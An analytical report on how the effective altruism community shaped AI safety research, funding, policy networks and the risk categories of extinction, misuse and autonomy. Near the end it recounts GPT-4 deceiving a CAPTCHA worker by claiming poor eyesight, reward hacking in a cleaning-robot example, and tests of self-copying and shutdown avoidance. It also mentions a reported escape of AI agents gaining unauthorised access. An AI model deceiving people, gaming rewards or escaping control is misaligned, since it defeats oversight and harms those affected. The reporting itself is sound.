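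Strauss and colleagues also looked at what companies choose to study, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

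Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation. A company that publishes research on the harm its product causes may lose customers or give evidence to people suing it. This could explain why everyday harms receive little attention, even if effective altruism had no influence. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the universities had no products to protect and their figure was only 6%. Part of the cause may be that outside researchers can't see how people use deployed systems, since the companies keep those records private.

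### Broader than its public image

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a very different conclusion about what safety research covers. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from eleven influential works, then screened 2,783 results down to 383.

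They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails because some of its training examples are mislabelled. Others covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, or machines that take dangerous actions while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested practical remedies. In this account, AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and medicines safer, and the public wrongly equates it with the fear of extinction.

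The search terms make this result less surprising. Engineers have long used "robust" for a system that copes with bad data, so a search for that word will find many papers by people who have never considered themselves part of AI safety. The review also ended in November 2023, left out the forums, and included few preprints. It therefore missed much of the writing in which the community discusses extinction, as Silva and Oduro's study did.

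A broad field can also leave out the harms that critics care about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some papers on privacy, but much of the breadth they describe comes from research on technical faults. A hiring model could handle noisy data perfectly and still reject qualified applicants because of their race. Their review is good evidence that safety research isn't all about extinction, but much weaker evidence that it gives discrimination enough attention.

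In their follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered some of the missing work by adding 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compared the enlarged collection with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. The safety papers still dealt most often with faulty design and evaluation, such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. But instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, were now among the most frequent concerns within another large category. This supports the reply that the community's distinctive worries are easier to find outside conferences, even though the follow-up excluded blog posts.

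Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that researchers in both fields study for different reasons. Ethics researchers want people to get an explanation they can act on when a machine makes a decision about them, whereas safety researchers want to look inside a model to monitor and control it. Both groups worry about misleading benchmarks and weak governance. The abstracts have become more similar over time, mainly because safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics abstracts. This could mean safety researchers are taking up ethical questions or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, that more people now write with the same AI tools.

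### How much depends on the word "safety"

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's simple conception of AI safety, which includes any effort to reduce harm from AI, nearly all of the ethics papers in these studies would count as safety papers. Smaller differences in how papers are classified also change the results greatly. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27% of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the other 73% under reliability or general machine learning.

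Researchers thus broadly agree on what AI ethics is but not on what AI safety is. This disagreement also limits what we can conclude about the critique from the co-authorship study. Most of the "safety" researchers in that network probably work on robustness or explainability, so their separation from ethics researchers shows a divide between technical and social research. It doesn't show that researchers concerned with extinction work mostly with one another.

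The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, uses an even wider definition. *How we define AI safety tools* says ETO's staff wrote their own definition because no authoritative one existed, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls it "very broad". The national figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply a total of roughly 56,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024. At least 21% had an author at an American organisation and at least 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Tsinghua University in Beijing, with 588 articles, ranked second in the world, behind Carnegie Mellon and well ahead of Stanford and Berkeley. Few of these authors are likely to have any connection with effective altruism, so critics who call AI safety a narrow community must mean something much narrower by "AI safety" than ETO does.

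## Money and people: what funding and staffing records show

Most of the research that ETO counts would exist even if no philanthropist had worried about extinction. The much smaller field that critics mean relied for years on a few donors, who published many of their grants and their reasons for making them. These records are good evidence of who supported whom and when, but weaker evidence of what the support changed.

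The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation "jumpstarted" the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists thought seriously about the danger. One of its small early grants, $250,000 in 2019, went to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, which became the training programme MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, whose wife works at MATS, former fellows now make up a significant share of the safety teams at some leading companies and government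 bodies.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Under the terms given in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It said the case for the grant depended on this partnership, not on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

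Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted influence. It expected the organisations that built advanced AI to matter far more than those that only studied its risks. By working closely with one of them, it hoped to make safety research more respectable, improve the careers of people who did it, and help shape policy discussions. Critics who suspect a plan to bring one community's concerns into an AI company can cite these statements, though the plan was public and did not propose taking bias or privacy off OpenAI's agenda.

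The grant to OpenAI was eight times the $3.75 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI later that year, also over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI gained little from the money and a lot from the endorsement, which presented it as a safety venture. If so, each side influenced the other's standing, and OpenAI may have benefited more.

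It is hard to tell whether the board seat changed OpenAI, but OpenAI's move towards keeping some technologies private came too early for the grant to have caused it. When it launched in 2015, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought preventing misuse or accidents might require secrecy about some breakthroughs. By March 2017, OpenAI had announced that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining clear disagreement.

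Friendship could explain that change. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Alternatively, OpenAI may have thought harder about misuse.

### How much money, and from how few donors

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly joined Open Philanthropy as a major funder, then collapsed that November. The number of people working full time at AI safety organisations still grew, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with some 600 of the 2025 total in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. This growth doesn't show how much the field depended on the fund's money, because ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the collapse and the surge of interest that followed could have hidden the effect of losing one funder.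 The headcounts are rough, and they don't measure the size of effective altruism, because they include the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for their work on everyday harms.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for each funder as of 1 November. Manifund, which also makes grants in the field, describes many of these figures as best guesses.

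| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Sum | $566m | $1,852m |

The sums count some money twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025. Its share falls to about 54% in 2026, but the other funders are less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for the other $34 million. Both also support Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. The claim that the community is narrow is more convincing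 for its donors than for its members' backgrounds or co-authors.

A few grantmakers' opinions also have a lot of influence on what gets funded. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

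The newest large funder, the OpenAI Foundation, may have wider interests. According to Manifund, the foundation's work on "AI resilience" covers biological threats, cyberattacks and model safety, as well as AI's impact on young people. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November.

### Well funded compared with what?

In a reply to critics that eNCA published, Zachary Robinson said effective altruism has long given much more money to global health than to AI. He is probably right about the past. Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. But the amounts are now much closer. GiveWell, which directs donations to highly cost-effective health programmes, committed $418 million in 2025, less than the $566 million in Manifund's figures for AI safety. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*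 (2026), GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, about as much as Coefficient alone expects to give to AI safety.

Neither figure exactly matches effective altruism's giving. GiveWell doesn't handle all of the movement's health donations, and some AI safety funders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, aren't part of the movement. Still, a claim today that global health gets "much more" is incomplete without the years it covers.

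Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for AI ethics. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic called the funding for AI policy fellows and staff in Washington "overwhelmingly lopsided". That is plausible for Washington but may not hold for research. Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers between 2020 and 2025, so ethics research was getting funding from somewhere. Universities probably pay for much of it through salaries, which don't appear in lists of philanthropic grants.

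The AI industry is far richer than either field. By October 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). All the 2025 philanthropy in the table comes to about 4% of that. The companies also spend little on safety compared with their other work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the investment to a "rounding error". AI safety is well funded by the standards of philanthropic causes, but not for an effort to restrain the AI industry.

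### Anthropic's early staff and backers

Torres and Scribner give different accounts of whether Dario Amodei is an effective altruist, but they may disagree mostly about how to use the term. According to the AFP report in eNCA, he was a key figure in the movement's early days and now distances himself from it. People can take part in a movement without adopting its name.

The records make the label less important. In 2017 Amodei advised the movement's largest AI safety funder and shared a house with its director. Bordelon found further ties at Anthropic, which Amodei helped start after leaving OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND and a prominent effective altruist, had joined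 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help govern the company. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he now works at the company.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated any of this and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule. According to Manifund, the equity Coefficient acquires in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies goes by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's policy grants don't depend on how well those companies do. The rule deals with profit, but people can also go easy on a company because they are married to its president or believe it is safer than its competitors.

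### Fellows in Washington, researchers in London

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the fellows who became the first cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in government. Bordelon reported that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity, and another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

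Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried about Congress being distracted. Congress might deal with AI only once, he said, and "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual readers could not test for this kind of distraction.

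Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing them. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

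The number of fellows also overstates how many worked on AI bills. One senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and worked mostly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on policy related to a semiconductor law. Both supporters and critics of the network told Bordelon that it had grown because Washington had so few technical experts.

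Much more money went to think tanks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. RAND received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. On 19 April that year Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified to senators about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

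This is the closest these records come to tracing a grant's influence all the way to a politician's opinion, but the evidence for two of the steps is weak. Alstott was already circulating the plan in the month RAND received its AI grant, so the grant probably didn't inspire it. Romney's word "underscored" suggests he was already frightened before the hearing. RAND also said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Not everyone in the network wanted the same policy, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

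Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce had public money and did not need philanthropists to pay its staff, so the accusation there is about whom it hired. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but he gave no names or numbers. Checking the claim would require a list of the taskforce's staff with their previous employers and funders, and ideally a list of the AI ethics researchers who applied or declined to join.

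Later British funding came from more than one community. The taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, has an alignment research fund of more than £27 million. According to Manifund, its backers include a philanthropic AI safety fund as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

### Campaign money and new fortunes

The money that AI companies and their investors spent on the 2026 elections shows that people who want AI regulation now face well-funded opponents. But developers had published their risk categories years earlier, so this spending can't explain them.

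The main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave that amount to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the related non-profit had raised at least $80 million by the end of June.

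Groups in favour of safety rules had by then spent nearly $28 million on elections, against their opponents' $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Neither side gained much from this spending. Sledge (2026) analysed campaign finance records for *The Intercept* in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, lost his primary. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with support from AI super PACs also lost in November. Elections depend on many things besides AI, but these results are a reason to be cautious about treating spending as a measure of influence.

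Anthropic's share sale could matter far more. Months before the shares began trading in November, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving said they were preparing for large new donations, though Coefficient said it was unclear how much would arrive or when. People in effective altruism have talked of $100 billion or more in pledged or intended gifts from Anthropic's staff and investors. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, but if even a tenth of that $100 billion reached AI safety, it would be more than five times the total Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

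In 2017 a philanthropic funder gave money to an AI company and gained a seat on its board. Money from AI companies may now go to philanthropic funders. This money comes too late to have influenced the original risk categories, but it could influence how people revise them.

### From shared ties to a coordinated plan

Justin Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper *Stanford Review*. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies published a letter calling on the government to slow the automation of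 AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.

Some of the connections Wang lists are easy to check. Encode's public donor list, for example, includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other connections prove little. Wang notes that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley held that post from 2024 to 2025, after the fund had collapsed in 2022. Wang also says Lieu accepted donations from Anthropic. American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so such donations come from a company's employees, owners and political committee.

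A large hack by AI agents would give people good reason to act quickly, so the speed of the response doesn't show planning either. Evidence of planning would be drafts or messages from before 21 July in which people planned to exploit such an incident. Old jobs, forum accounts and matching donations show that people share a network, and perhaps opinions, but not that they agreed on a campaign.

### Selecting, filling a gap or persuading

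A grant can increase a community's influence in at least three ways. The funder may select people who already agree with it, pay for work that nobody else would support, or change what people believe.

The clearest pattern in the records is that funders chose people who already shared their views. Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" before it gave them any money, and it supported a think tank whose head already shared its concerns. Agreement between grantees and their funder therefore doesn't show that the money changed their opinions. Choosing whom to fund still gives the funder influence, because a grant can let someone work full-time on a concern they held privately and can lead to an invitation to testify.

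Grant dates help show where funders filled a gap. In 2015 hardly anyone besides Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety research, so without its grants much of that work would probably have started later or not at all. That argument is weaker for grants made after 2023, when governments and companies were also funding the research.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) justifies its focus in similar terms, arguing that preventing catastrophe is a public good that markets neglect, that competition discourages companies from investing in safety, and that governments have responded slowly. But much of this also applies to everyday harms. If a hiring model unfairly rejects an applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant rather than the developer, and governments have often been slow to address such harms too. To choose catastrophe, Coefficient therefore needed a reason beyond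 neglect. It had to judge that catastrophes matter more, or that its money could do more to prevent them.

Persuasion is the hardest to find in these records. Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient on its "global health and wellbeing" grants, which also cover US policy. He at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but writes that he changed his mind as AI kept progressing faster than he expected. Coefficient was funding AI safety before and after he changed his mind, so the funding alone doesn't explain the change, although years of conversation with those colleagues may have helped persuade him.

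Surveying Horizon's applicants would be a better test. Researchers could ask them which AI risks Congress should deal with first, ask again a year or two later, and compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups gave similar answers at the start but different ones at the end, the fellowship would have changed what people believed. If their answers stayed similar, its main effect would be to place people who already held those beliefs in policy jobs.

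## Where extinction, misuse and autonomy came from as risk categories

Finding out what the community contributed to the risk categories means comparing what its members wrote with what others had written before them, since a grant to write about AI risk doesn't show where the ideas came from. The first frontier safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between September 2023 and May 2024, drew on three ideas: extinction, misuse and autonomy. Extinction is an outcome, while misuse and autonomy are ways AI might cause it. Companies test whether a model can copy itself to another computer or help someone make a pathogen, but none tests whether it can cause extinction. The history of the extinction idea therefore helps explain why companies look for dangerous abilities at all, and the histories of misuse and autonomy explain which abilities they look for.

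### Loss of control before effective altruism

The fear that machines would take over predates electronic computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would rule the world and wanted people to destroy them all. Muehlhauser later worked at Open Philanthropy.

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing told a British audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He cited Butler and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turing gave this danger one sentence and proposed no remedy. A few lines earlier, he had considered the fear that intellectuals would lose their jobs to machines and judged it probably mistaken.

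In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how people might lose control of machines. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener reasoned that such a machine might act faster than people could work out what it was doing, so they might not know when to switch it off until it was too late. They therefore had to be sure beforehand that they had given it the purpose they really wanted, a challenge AI researchers now call the alignment problem. His examples included a factory that makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt and a military program that wins a war game on points but sacrifices the country.

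The statistician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing in the Second World War, added the idea of self-improvement. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" could end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes, Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1970 he doubted that people could simply cut its power. He thought the machine might recommend well-paid operators with secure jobs, and later replace them with robots.

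Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good knew Turing, so these were not three independent discoveries. But all three wrote more than forty years before effective altruism existed, and none of them needed longtermism to find the danger plausible. The community may still have rescued the idea from neglect. Good wanted someone to start an association to study the problem, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. But Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite.

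### From a mailing list to the extinction statement

The people who revived the idea knew one another. According to lukeprog, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the writers who later developed ideas from the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) was a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments, including Bostrom. In one of the chapter's scenarios, researchers build an intelligent program by accumulating algorithms that work, without understanding how the algorithms work together, and still feel sure the result will be friendly. Yudkowsky thought this misplaced confidence, more than ignorance itself, was the obvious path to catastrophe.

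Bostrom had already supplied much of the vocabulary in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It classes a stolen car as personal and endurable, a genocide as local and terminal, and an existential risk as global and terminal. By this measure, a world war fought with conventional weapons would count as endurable, and so could a discriminatory hiring model that harmed millions of people.

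Bostrom added that an endurable risk could still be very serious, but he also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters in history were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Of the early texts, his gives the clearest reason for ranking everyday harms lower or leaving them out.

Bostrom's own list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct is quite unlike the companies' later frameworks. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, a risk those frameworks don't cover. Nuclear war was second, and third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and an engineered virus fifth.

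Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI to a much larger audience in 2014. According to a commentary from the IEET, a think tank he co-founded, the book describes three kinds of "malignant failure". In one, a machine achieves the goal its programmers gave it, but in a way they would hate. Wiener had made much the same point with his bottle factory example.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is harder to place because he seems to have started worrying on his own and later drawn on the community's work. He and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded in the first edition of their standard AI textbook, published in 1995, and he often cites Wiener on the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose. The textbook's third edition cited Yudkowsky's chapter. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a forum introduction to the subject, quotes Russell warning of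 "species-ending problems". *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) named Russell and Bostrom as prominent endorsers of AI safety and identified extinction as the field's distinctive risk, as inequality was for fairness research and accidents were for robotics.

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories from the AI field (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

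Other signatories included Angela Kane, a former UN representative for disarmament, the climate scientist Alan Robock, and Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the same award with Hinton and Bengio, was among those who had not signed.

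Many of the signatories had made their careers well outside the community, so the statement is good evidence that the concern was no longer confined to it. It is weaker evidence that they had reached the concern independently, because the Center for AI Safety wrote it and everyone else decided only whether to sign.

Not every signatory believed that AI could cause human extinction. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed although he did not believe this. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered risks "worth taking seriously" but no cause for panic. He also agreed with Seth Lazar and two other commentators that more urgent harms from AI deserved greater weight.

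### Misuse and the older work on weapons

The fear that AI will help people make weapons has a different history and developed mostly among officials, biologists and computer-security specialists. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons of comparable effect. In 2023 OpenAI's first framework had a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which is nearly the same list.

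Biologists had also worried about misuse for decades. In 1972, governments agreed a treaty to ban biological weapons. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that scientists review certain experiments in advance because others might misuse the results. Bostrom was learning from biologists when he warned of engineered viruses in 2002. His main evidence was that Australian researchers had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier.

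Red-teaming came from computer security. In a 1974 evaluation for the US Air Force, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described how they had broken into Multics, an operating system the military wanted to use for secret work.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) combined these traditions with the community's own concerns. At least seven of its 26 authors worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge or at Open Philanthropy. At least five came from other fields. Two worked for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, two for the cybersecurity company Endgame, and one for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Paul Scharre, one of the two from the think tank, had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy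 on autonomous weapons.

The report divided misuse into threats to digital security, such as hacking and automated phishing; physical security, such as drone attacks; and political security, such as mass surveillance and propaganda tailored to individuals. People from the community's leading institutes thus listed surveillance as an AI danger five years before any company published a framework. None of the first three frameworks had a category for it, and that can't be because nobody in the community had thought of it.

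The best-known demonstration of misuse came from a drug company and two specialists in weapons control. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how people might abuse its technology. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the experiment that followed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The company's software normally proposed molecules that might treat diseases and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted to be even more toxic.

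Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so they couldn't say how accurate the predictions were. The experiment showed that specialised AI software could suggest toxic molecules to an expert chemist, whereas companies that test chatbots mainly want to know whether a model could guide someone with little training through the practical work. The experiment is good evidence that specialists in weapons control had started to worry about AI for their own reasons, but not that chatbots would be much help to someone trying to make a weapon.

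American national-security specialists had a similar worry by 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its final report that AI might help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen. Jason Matheny, the effective altruist who later headed RAND, was one of the fifteen commissioners, so this example is not entirely independent of the community. Most of the others were technology executives, scientists and former officials, who had their own reasons to worry about new weapons.

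Specialists in biological threats also helped test language models before the first framework appeared. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that it had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours to find out whether its models could give harmful biological information that an attacker could not easily find elsewhere.

### From accidents to autonomous replication

Many histories of technical AI safety begin with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote it when they were working at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

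- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what people want although they have time to check only some of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with a wet mop and puts it into an electrical socket.
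- **Distributional shift:** it uses methods it learned in a factory in an office, where they may be dangerous.

Roytburg and Miller present "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. They connect side effects, for example, with Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. There is a real resemblance, and Amodei and Christiano had close ties to the community. But an engineer who thought human extinction absurd could still have worked on all five of the paper's problems. The paper argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios risked making the discussion needlessly speculative.

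"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have mattered more for how it divided up the subject. The paper expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but focused on accidents as a different class of problem. It therefore treated discrimination as a separate subject from AI safety. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it becomes a problem if companies later use the same boundary to decide which harms deserve binding commitments.

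Autonomy risk later came to mean an AI trying to copy itself or avoid shutdown, which the example of a robot breaking a vase doesn't cover. Writers and programmers outside the community had imagined much of this risk. Lukeprog's timeline includes Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about a program that spreads between computers, improves itself and fakes its own death. In 1988 the Morris worm, a real program with no intelligence, copied itself onto thousands of computers. But neither novelists nor security engineers had produced a test for deciding whether an AI model was safe to release.

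ARC Evals created a test for autonomy in AI models. Beth Barnes led the group as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded, and it became the independent organisation METR in December 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC Evals early versions to test whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The testers found the early versions ineffective at these tasks, but they did not test the final version.

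In one exercise GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Many newspapers repeated the story, often without mentioning that the testers had helped the model. In August 2023 ARC Evals published a more systematic study of "autonomous replication and adaptation". It gave four AI agents twelve related tasks, and they completed only the easiest.

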